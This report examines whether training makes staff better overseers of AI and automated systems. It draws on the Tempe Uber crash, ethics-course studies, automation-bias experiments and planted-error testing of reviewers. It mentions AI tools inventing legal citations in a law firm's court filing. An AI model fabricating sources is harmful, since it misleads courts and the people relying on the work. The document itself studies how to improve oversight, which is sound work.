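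The strongest evidence that training can change behaviour at work comes from occupational safety. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and Canada's Institute for Work & Health jointly reviewed 22 randomised trials of safety training. They found strong evidence that the training improved workers' safety behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduced injuries, illness or symptoms. They recommended that employers keep training their staff but not expect large effects on health.

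Training may prevent injuries even if there is "insufficient evidence" that it does. Serious injuries are rare, so a trial needs many people to detect a reduction. For example, if 2% of workers would be injured in a year and training cut that to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 workers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Changes in behaviour are much easier to measure.

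Many safety behaviours are also easier to teach than spotting a wrong score. A worker can learn to put on gloves before handling a chemical, and a supervisor can see whether she does. The nearest equivalent at the benefits office is opening the payslips before acting on a score. The safety trials make it more plausible that a course could establish this habit, especially if managers check for it. But a caseworker can open the payslips and still miss the merged earnings, so the office should count how many wrong scores caseworkers catch as well as how often they open the payslips.

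### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. When it determined that a crash was imminent, its design prevented emergency braking and left the response to the operator.

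The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. It named her distraction as the probable cause and ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the automated system as factors.

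More knowledge would therefore probably not have prevented the crash. A driving test might not have revealed the problem, because most people would put their phone away with an examiner in the car. The vehicle had a camera facing the operator, so Uber could have checked how its operators behaved on ordinary trips.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, Fortune (2019) reported. A second operator might have noticed the phone. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, so avoiding a crash depended more on one person's attention.

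### Invented citations at a law firm

Eight years later, training failed to prevent a much simpler mistake at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that contained citations made up by AI tools and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Opposing lawyers pointed out the errors, and Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge in a letter.

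The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* quotes the firm as saying it has "comprehensive policies and training requirements" for using AI in legal work. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, the firm's letter describes mandatory modules that warn about invented material and tell lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm did not follow its own rules, and a second review also failed. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm is considering whether to improve its training and review processes.

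The training requirement doesn't prove that everyone who worked on the motion had completed the modules. Either they all had and didn't apply the training to an urgent filing, or some hadn't and the firm had not enforced its requirement. In both cases, the firm could have truthfully told a client who asked in March that it trained its lawyers to check AI citations.

Any lawyer with a legal database can also easily check whether a case exists. As in Tempe, the people responsible needed to do a check rather than learn a difficult skill. The example is therefore more relevant to a caseworker who never opens the payslips than to one who studies them and misses the discrepancy.

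### What two failures can prove

The Tempe crash and the court filing show that people who know how to supervise an AI system do not always do so, and how such a failure can happen. They cannot be used to estimate how often it happens, because both became public only after something had gone wrong. Operators who brake in time and lawyers who delete invented citations before filing do not attract the same attention.

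Even a long list of failures doesn't solve the problem. Mukunda (2026) writes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, a column on the law firm's apology, that a database of similar incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involve small firms or people representing themselves. The increase could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more people use AI, or that judges and opponents now look harder for invented cases.

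To judge whether training helps, we would need to know how many trained and untrained people did the same work without failing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 lawyers, 20 file invented citations in a year, ten with AI training and ten without. If 900 of the lawyers were trained, about 1.1% of the trained and 10% of the untrained failed, and training looks very effective. If only 100 were trained, the percentages are reversed, and the trained lawyers look far more careless. Newspapers would have the same ten stories about trained lawyers in both cases.

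## Does ethics training change conduct under pressure?

Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had instructions to verify everything, and the operator in Tempe knew her job was to watch the road. Many AI courses include an ethics module, in the hope that people who understand why a check matters will do it even when it is awkward. At the benefits office, the module might explain how wrong scores harm claimants and remind caseworkers that they share responsibility for the result.

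Suppose a caseworker opens the payslips and sees that a claimant's score of 91 is based on another man's earnings. It is four o'clock, she is six claims short of her daily target, and her manager has been complaining about delays. Overriding the score requires a written explanation, and reporting the fault takes another 20 minutes. An evaluator could measure whether she recognises that the office is about to treat the claimant unfairly, whether she says she would report the fault, or whether she reports it that afternoon. Evaluations of ethics training often fail to separate these outcomes, although she could recognise the problem, answer quiz questions about it correctly and still not report it.

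Staff can recognise wrongdoing without reporting it outside their company. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut emissions to legal levels only when it detected an official test. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, note that software engineers objected to management about the software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. A course on recognising unethical software would have taught those engineers something they already knew.

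### What evaluations of ethics courses measure

Ethics courses teach people something. In 2017, Logan Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies of ethics instruction in the sciences, with more than 10,000 participants. The average gain was about half a standard deviation, slightly less than the average learning gain from workplace training in general.

Most of the outcomes behind that average were knowledge, attitudes, moral reasoning and decisions about written cases. Researchers often call the last of these "ethical decision-making", but participants usually just choose from a list of responses to an imaginary situation, and they lose nothing by choosing well. The average gain therefore mostly reflects what trainees recognise and what they say they would do. It can't show how they behaved afterwards, when an honest result threatened a grant or a publication.

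Reviews of business ethics courses differ on how well they work. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009) combined results from 25 programmes and found minimal impact. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) is more encouraging about focused workshops for professionals, but also reports considerable problems with many of the measures evaluators used. An employer who cites the good result for workshops should check what the workshops improved.

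A course can improve one outcome without improving another, which is why *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, recommends analysing them separately. *Knowledge, Awareness, and Attitudes about Research Ethics among Dental Faculty* describes a survey of 125 dental teachers at two universities in the Middle East. Previous ethics training predicted awareness of ethical principles and of what ethics committees do, but not scores on questions about research ethics, which averaged only 40%. A survey can't show that the training caused the awareness, since people who care about ethics may be more likely to sign up.

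Healthcare has similar studies. *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals* reviewed 27 articles, 16 of which looked at the effects of training. Most of those 16 reported better knowledge, attitudes, values or competencies. In *Exploring the perceived benefits of ethics education for laboratory professionals*, staff said that training had brought ethics to the front of their minds and reminded them why they worked as they did. They may well be right, but staff who kept cutting corners after the course could have said the same.

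Some attempts to improve ethics may even backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an exercise meant to discourage habits such as leaving out inconvenient results. The exercise didn't have the intended effect, and if anything it seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise those habits. The paper also cites evidence that ethics training has left some trainees overconfident about their ability to handle ethical problems. This would be a particular risk at the benefits office if caseworkers finished the training believing they were too fair-minded to approve an unfair score.

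There is even less evidence about AI ethics courses for working staff. A search of preprints and open journal archives up to early October 2026 found no evaluation from 2025 or 2026 that measured what staff did on the job after a course in AI ethics or responsible AI. Such a search can miss studies, and employers may have unpublished results. Still, an employer who buys such a course today will struggle to find independent evidence that it changes conduct.

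A newer questionnaire for people who study or work in computing wouldn't fill that gap. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) includes statements such as "I am confident in my skills to uphold ethical conduct in software engineering". Other statements cover whether people can voice their views on ethics effectively, and whether they believe institutions would deal properly with a report. The answers about institutions could help the benefits office, because caseworkers have little reason to report a fault if they expect nothing to happen. The answers about confidence have the same weakness as other self-ratings.

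### Reading a professional code

Many ethics courses ask staff to read a code of conduct. McNamara and colleagues tested whether reading one affects software developers' decisions, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

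Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Roughly half learned only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The others learned that the backbone was the ACM code, read a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, mostly based on real dilemmas, such as collecting user data, being honest with a customer and taking a company's data home. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

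McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen case, and the table shows how many people said they would write the software to evade the test.

| | Saw the ACM code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

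Forty percent of the professionals would have written the software, even though 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Nothing was at stake in the questionnaire, so they might have behaved worse in a real job, where they could lose a promotion for refusing. They might also have behaved better, because a developer at work can ask questions or propose another solution.

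The experiment is too small to show that the code had no effect. By a rough calculation from the professionals' answers, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 13 percentage points in willingness to evade the test to a rise of 24. A company would care about a fall of 13 points. The other group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general message about ethics. It also measured only intentions, a limit that McNamara and colleagues acknowledge along with the limits of their sample. They cite experiments in other fields, which had mixed results. Several of those experiments found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

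When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 students would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw how their own choices resembled well-known scandals. However, students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway. Telling a random half of a class about the scandal would be an easy way to test the idea. The benefits office could do something similar with the merged earnings record, which would give caseworkers a specific case to remember as well as a principle.

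A code can also help in ways that a questionnaire wouldn't detect. If a manager tells a developer to hide a fault, the developer can cite the code as a reason to refuse. This only works if the employer accepts the reason, and a code leaves much of the detail open. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes are poorly suited to guiding engineers and that teams should instead discuss ethical questions as they arise during development, focusing on decisions they can influence. The paper does not test whether such discussions change products.

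### Contradicting a surgeon

Hospitals have studied pressure from authority more closely than most employers, because a patient can die if a junior colleague keeps quiet. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomised trial with anaesthetists who had finished their training. The trial ran in Boston between 2008 and 2011, during a compulsory crisis-management course. Its registry entry, *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, lists 71 participants.

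Raemer and colleagues watched anaesthetists in a simulated operation. Some had attended a workshop on speaking up beforehand. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for an objection. Watching how people respond gives much better evidence than a quiz about what they would do. The workshop produced no significant improvement in speaking up in any of the three situations.

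With about 35 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If half of the untrained anaesthetists would object in a given situation, the trial would reliably detect an improvement only if the workshop raised that share to about 80%. The result is a good reason not to expect a dramatic change from a single workshop, but it doesn't show that teaching people to speak up is useless.

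The discussions after the simulation may be more useful to an employer. The anaesthetists said they had held back because they were unsure whether there was a problem, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions. It helped to know how to word a concern, to be certain about the consequences or to get a second opinion. A caseworker who can't tell a merged record from a second job will have the same doubts about contradicting her manager. An hour of training on the benefit rules might help her speak up more than an hour on courage would.

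The person in charge can also strongly affect whether people speak up. In a 2014 experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 55 medical students assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged the others, and later gave a plainly mistaken instruction. About 82% of the encouraged students objected, compared with 30% of the others. The students had no ethics or communication course between the surgeon's remarks and the mistake. Experienced staff might be less influenced than students, but the 52-point gap is far larger than most training effects in this field.

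Hostility may also make people worse at the task. Cheney's *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* describes an experiment in which trainee anaesthetists managed a simulated haemorrhage. Those who worked with an actor playing an impatient surgeon performed worse than the others. A manager at the benefits office who snaps at caseworkers for delays may therefore cause them to miss wrong scores, as well as discourage them from reporting the ones they notice. The EU AI Act requires overseers to have authority, but a formal right to override scores won't protect a caseworker from a manager who resents overrides.

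### Working against the clock

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI system. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

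The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. They then looked for cases where someone was right on their own but wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
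| Reliance on the AI estimate, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Right answers overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The countdown made people rely more on the AI, but it didn't increase the number of right answers they abandoned. When people abandoned a right answer, their new estimate was further from the truth with the countdown than without it, though with only 19 such cases in each condition this could be chance. The AI reduced the average error both with and without the countdown, so an office that removed the AI to protect staff from bad advice might make their decisions worse.

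The AI's advice brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but slightly increased the number on the wrong side of the threshold that would affect a patient's test. Across both conditions, participants adopted advice that moved their estimates across this threshold in 67 cases, correcting a mistake in 29 and giving up a right answer in 38.

The figure of 7% for overturned answers is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many for which the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But a pathologist who estimated the same image twice without AI would also sometimes change sides. The experiment had no such comparison, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in real work comes from a pile of specimens, not a countdown for each one.

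*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure. Participants with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. The result for experience fits the earlier results for experienced radiologists, although experience wasn't randomly assigned.

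Longer deadlines can also change how people use AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They estimated how much of the work each developer had handed to AI, by simulating the steps the developer would otherwise have taken. The average was 45% with one hour and 31% with four. Developers who handed over more work generally knew less about how their application worked, although some used AI to learn and understood the result well.

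That loss of understanding matters for oversight because a developer who doesn't know how the program works will find it harder to notice its mistakes. The figures depend on the simulated steps being realistic, and Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to test their measure, not the effect of deadlines. But the result is consistent with the pathologists' behaviour.

Neither experiment tested ethics training, so they can't show whether a course would protect people from these effects. But they do suggest why it might not. A caseworker with a minute for each claim may care a great deal about fairness and still approve a wrong score, because she runs out of time before reading the payslip that would have made her question it.

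### Launch dates and paid work

Commercial pressure is harder to simulate, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues analysed the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees from five continents. Participants' concerns included privacy, surveillance, advertising and military uses of their work, and ranged in scope from a particular bug to whether their industry should exist.

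These software engineers recognised ethical problems with little trouble but had more trouble acting on them, because of their employers' incentives and their own insecure circumstances. Someone who needs a job to stay in a country or support a family risks more by refusing a task than a colleague with savings does. Widder and colleagues conclude that efforts to improve ethics should help people not only identify problems but also gain the power to resolve them, especially by acting together.

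In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, also from 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the accounts of workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into technology products. The workers said they struggled to get attention for ethics when everybody was focused on the next launch. Their companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they needed. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

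A lack of awareness is unlikely to explain these difficulties, since the people in Ali's study worked on AI ethics for a living. But interviews can't show how often commercial pressure overrides good intentions. People with a frustrating story may be more willing to take part, and someone who kept quiet may rather blame the company than admit to being afraid. The studies also didn't compare trained workers with untrained ones. They are best read as an account of what stops people from acting, which an employer could check for in its own organisation.

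Group discussions may help less than their organisers hope. In *Power and Play* (2024), three corporate teams and a team of activists played a game designed to start a broad conversation about AI ethics. The game let people voice criticism and perhaps discover colleagues who shared their concerns. The researchers thought it unlikely to change products directly, because the players were discussing an imaginary situation and power within the team still affected what they would say. This is an early finding from only four teams, but it is a useful warning for offices that plan to hold informal ethics discussions without changing caseloads.

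### Rehearsal and whole teams

The best case for training comes from programmes in which people practise speaking up. Pian-Smith and colleagues taught trainee anaesthetists the "two-challenge rule", under which a person who gets no satisfactory answer raises the concern a second time and then seeks help. In simulated obstetric cases, the trainees challenged other doctors more often and more effectively after the teaching than before it.

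This result is more encouraging than the one for experienced anaesthetists. Trainees may have had more to learn, or may have been less set in their habits. But they may also have improved because they had already done one simulation and knew what to expect. Raemer and colleagues' trial had an untrained group that could reveal this kind of improvement, so its disappointing result deserves more weight. Both studies took place in a simulator, where the surgeon couldn't damage anyone's career.

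Airlines have gone much further with crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate, share work and challenge one another's decisions. One of the accidents that led to it killed ten people near Portland, Oregon, in 1978, when a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low but had not warned the captain forcefully enough. US investigators recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and teaching crew members to be more assertive. An ethics module for caseworkers would cover only the second part of that recommendation, because it would not teach their managers to listen.

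The training has a fairly good record on behaviour. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations and found that participants generally liked the training, learned from it and often behaved better in simulators or on flights. They couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

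As with pilots' regular checks, accident figures can't show whether the training prevents crashes, because flying was becoming safer for other reasons too. Robert Helmreich and colleagues reported in 1999 that some pilots rejected the training and that others' support for its principles faded over time, even with refresher courses.

Some of the most impressive results come from surgery, where hospitals borrowed the airlines' methods. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet. Surgical mortality fell by 18% in a year at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses learned together to challenge one another when they saw a risk. They also introduced checklists, briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, and the programme's staff supported them for a year.

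The researchers didn't assign hospitals to the training at random, so better-run hospitals might have joined earlier. The programme also changed so many things at once that researchers can't tell how much the training contributed. For example, a briefing gives a nurse a set time to raise a concern, which may matter more than what she learned in class. But an employer can still benefit from a combination that works without knowing how much each part contributed.

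An equivalent practice session would be easy to try in the benefits office. A caseworker could practise telling her manager that she is setting a score aside because it is based on another man's earnings, and the manager could practise asking for the evidence instead of mentioning the target. The office would then need to allow the extra 20 minutes on a real claim, or the caseworker would soon learn that it had not been serious about the practice.

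### No effect, or no evidence?

Awareness training alone has improved people's knowledge of ethics and their reasoning about written cases, and it has sometimes changed their attitudes. Nobody has shown that it makes staff more likely to challenge an AI system when doing so would take extra time or displease their manager, mostly because nobody has published a suitable test.

Research has produced strong evidence that short face-comparison courses didn't improve accuracy. There is no equally strong evidence that ethics training fails to change conduct, because the experiment on the ACM code and the trial of the speaking-up workshop were both too small to rule out a modest benefit. No results have been published on whether AI ethics courses change conduct.

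The phishing experiments measured real behaviour among thousands of employees and found little benefit from training, which gives some reason for pessimism about ethics training. They don't settle whether an ethics module would help the caseworker at four o'clock, because clicking on a fake email is usually a lapse of attention, while she has already noticed the problem and is deciding whether to act.

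Neither the benefits office nor its critics can therefore claim to know whether the module will make the caseworker report the fault. The office has the stronger reason to find out, because it relies on the module to protect claimants. It could begin by giving the module to some teams a few months before the others and counting how many genuine faults each group reports. If the teams that take it first don't report more, the office should ask caseworkers what happened to the last person who reported a fault.

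## Can an organisation test its staff's oversight?

The office can't tell from the number of faults a team reports how many the team missed. A team that reports six may have missed one or sixty. The office can therefore plant seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. Since the office knows how many it planted, it can work out what share of them its caseworkers caught.

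In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to suggestions about radar monitoring and industrial inspection that Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

### Building and running the test

The office should start by listing the errors that would do the most harm, using appeals, audits and the supplier's notes on known faults. The list should include both the merged earnings record and a wrongly low score that hides an underpayment, because people who practise on only one kind of failure may keep missing the others. It should leave out errors that nothing in the file contradicts, because those require a better screen.

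Somebody then writes case files with known answers, and two experienced caseworkers solve each file without seeing the answer. If either reaches a different answer, the file isn't ready. Each file with a wrong score also needs a matching file with a correct one, like the claim in which the second job may be real.

The planted files go into the ordinary queue at both busy and quiet times, because the timing could matter. EU rules limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image inspection to prevent their performance from declining. However, the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time.

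Recording only whether the caseworker rejected the score would lose much of the information the test could provide. Suppose 100 caseworkers each receive the merged record. Seventy open the payslips, 55 notice the mismatch, 45 work out that the earnings belong to another man and pay the claim, and 12 tell the technicians. A lesson on reading payslips might help the 25 who opened them and still got the claim wrong, but it wouldn't help the 30 who never looked. Most of the 45 who corrected the claim didn't report the fault, so it could still affect other people.

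Feedback should come straight after the decision, while the caseworker still remembers the file. It should show her the evidence she missed or, if she questioned a correct score, why the score was right. The office retests with new files some months later.

An organisation needs to retest its staff because people's reliance on a system can change as they use it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) model three ways this could happen: automation bias grows, people start ignoring alerts, or they gradually learn when to rely on the system. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. A caseworker's test result in her first week with the risk score may therefore be a poor predictor of her result in the thirtieth week.

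### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Many airports test their security staff every day with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners know that the airport does this but not when. If they see something suspicious, they press a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, they check the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

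The images are practice as well as a test. Real bombs are extremely rare in luggage, and people tend to overlook things they seldom see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners. All the screeners had the required training and certification, so their certificates could not have separated the better ones from the worse ones. Buser and colleagues checked whether hit rates on the projected images could, by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through in their bags.

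Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests. Those whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, enough to raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%. This is good evidence that projected images measure a real ability, though it comes from a single airport. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and no correlation in another.

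The difficulty of the test affected detection more than differences between screeners did. The odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. If an office plants only obvious errors, mediocre reviewers could therefore score very well.

Screeners at one airport judged about a third of projected images to be unrealistic. In Buser and colleagues' data, hit rates were higher for projected images than for real items, so a screener who catches 90% of projected weapons may catch a smaller share of real ones.

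The test also became less informative over time. After two and a half years the average hit rate had risen to at least 90%, and so many screeners scored near the top that it was hard to tell them apart. They may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only a small share of the pictures each year.

A more basic flaw is that the records contained no usable false alarm rate. Screeners also reject bags for legitimate reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system counted these rejections together with mistaken ones. Somebody who pressed the button for every bag would therefore have had a perfect score. A separate test can supply the missing rate. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) describes one for job applicants that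 uses 256 X-ray images, only half of which contain a gun or a knife.

### Planted errors in office documents

Researchers from Boston University and the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) have tried something similar with AI and office work. Bedard (2026) registered the trial in January as *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, and Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reported the results in a preliminary draft from March, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Managers in human resources (HR) and finance had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents, all containing planted errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same in each case.

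The analysis covers 813 managers with at least two years' professional experience who reviewed such documents at least once a quarter. Those who believed they were checking the work of an AI tool caught 41% of the planted errors on average, and about 71% of the things they flagged were real errors. The time limit and the low stakes may have made them less thorough than usual.

The label made no clear difference overall, but it seemed to matter to managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Among them, those checking the "AI employee" scored about 16% lower than those checking the AI tool, on a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right. They made up 23% of managers in an earlier survey for the same study. If the final sample had the same proportion, this comparison rests on about 60 people for each label. The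 public registry entry doesn't mention the comparison, so readers can't tell whether the researchers had planned it.

Summaries of the trial are less careful. BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports 18% fewer errors but omits that the overall effect was close to zero. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* explains this, but it and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers a July version of the paper, both suggest that managers checked the human's work most carefully. In the March draft, managers who thought they were checking a human's work did no better overall than those who thought they were checking an AI tool's.

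The trial also tested whether managers knew when they needed help. When a second reviewer was free, 97% of those checking the AI tool asked for one. The researchers then rewarded managers who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching more than half. With these incentives, 46% asked, and managers' choices matched their performance only 58% of the time, little better than chance. An office therefore can't count on caseworkers to ask for a second opinion on the files where they have missed something.

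The trial included no training, so it can't show whether a course would have helped. It does show that an employer can use planted errors to test document review in 20 minutes. The researchers varied the order of the documents so that each one appeared equally often in each position. An employer should do the same, or the last document will look harder than it is because people run out of time.

### Hits and false alarms

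The office can score its caseworkers with d′, the measure used to distinguish suspicion from judgement among the Estonian students. It is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate). For a caseworker who flags 70% of wrong scores and 10% of correct ones, d′ is z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. The table compares her with three invented colleagues and shows how each would handle 1,000 claims, five of them with wrong scores.

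| Caseworker | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Wrong scores caught | Correct scores questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 3.5 | about 100 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 398 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5 | 995 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On hit rate alone, the caseworker who flags everything would be the best reviewer in the office, but her d′ is 0. (The formula has no value at exactly 0% or 100%. Analysts usually add half a file to the number flagged and one file to the total, which gives a d′ of 0 here if the test has equal numbers of wrong and correct scores.)

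A higher d′ doesn't necessarily make somebody the better choice. The suspicious caseworker catches one more error than the careful one but also questions about 300 more correct scores, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. The office might accept the extra work if the error would leave a family without income for months, but not if it would delay a letter by a day.

The office will struggle to find out what score is normal for professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments that measured whether people accept correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. The experiments used no agreed measure, and 20 of them tested novices. The office could give the test to its most experienced auditors first and use their results as a benchmark.

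### How many planted errors are enough?

A test with ten planted errors gives only a very rough estimate of one person's ability to catch errors. If a caseworker catches seven, the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If her true rate were 35%, she would catch seven or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 93%, she would catch seven or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. If she catches 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%.

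If caseworkers must catch seven errors out of ten to pass, someone whose true hit rate is 70% would fail about 35% of the time, and someone whose true rate is 50% would pass about 17% of the time. A short test can still identify very weak performance. If a caseworker catches one error out of ten, even the top of her interval is below 45%.

Buser and colleagues studied the same question using reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. On average over the four years, it took 125 projected images per screener to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

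They found that a standard formula predicted how reliability grows with the number of images. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first six months, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. For a test of ten images, k is 10 ÷ 93 and the formula gives about 0.2, so about 80% of the differences between people's scores would be due to luck. The exact figures apply to airport screeners, but ranking caseworkers on ten files could be similarly unreliable.

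Airports can collect hundreds of results because each projected image takes a screener very little time, whereas a planted claim takes a caseworker 15 minutes. If the office gave every caseworker one faulty file and a matching correct one each day, a caseworker would see 100 of each kind in about five months and spend 50 hours on them. Reaching 214 faulty files would take nearly a working year.

Measuring the office as a whole takes far less time. Suppose 100 caseworkers each review ten faulty files and ten correct ones, and together catch 700 of the 1,000 errors. The reviews would take 500 hours, and the interval for the average hit rate would be roughly 67% to 73%. It would be wider if some caseworkers were much better than others. The office should use many different files, or the result will apply only to the ten errors it chose. This test wouldn't identify the weakest reviewers with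 much confidence, but it would show the board what share of such errors staff miss.

### Problems with planted errors

People may work more carefully when they know somebody is testing them. Hiding the planted files in ordinary work mostly prevents this. The office can still be honest with staff by telling them that testing goes on all year, without saying which files are tests.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people look harder for things they find more often. If a caseworker checks 30 claims a day and five in every 1,000 real scores are wrong, she sees about one error a week. If the organisation plants one error a day, she sees nearly eight times as many. Her results then show how well she works at that higher error rate, and she may get worse if the planting stops. Planting ten errors a year would distort her work much less, though nothing removes the problem completely.

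Airports have found that fake threats can also create false security. A screener who has only ever seen projected weapons may assume that a bag is safe once told it contains no projection. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests with real items. In the benefits office, a caseworker might find a genuine fault, assume it's another test and not report it. Caseworkers have to be told to treat every fault as real, and nobody should get into trouble for reporting a planted one.

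Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, as planted items are at airports. The office can make them more realistic by copying errors from past appeals and removing any that experienced staff can tell are fake. It should also replace files that almost everybody gets right. But its collection can only include errors that somebody has already noticed or imagined, so the hardest real errors may be missing, and the test itself can't fix that.

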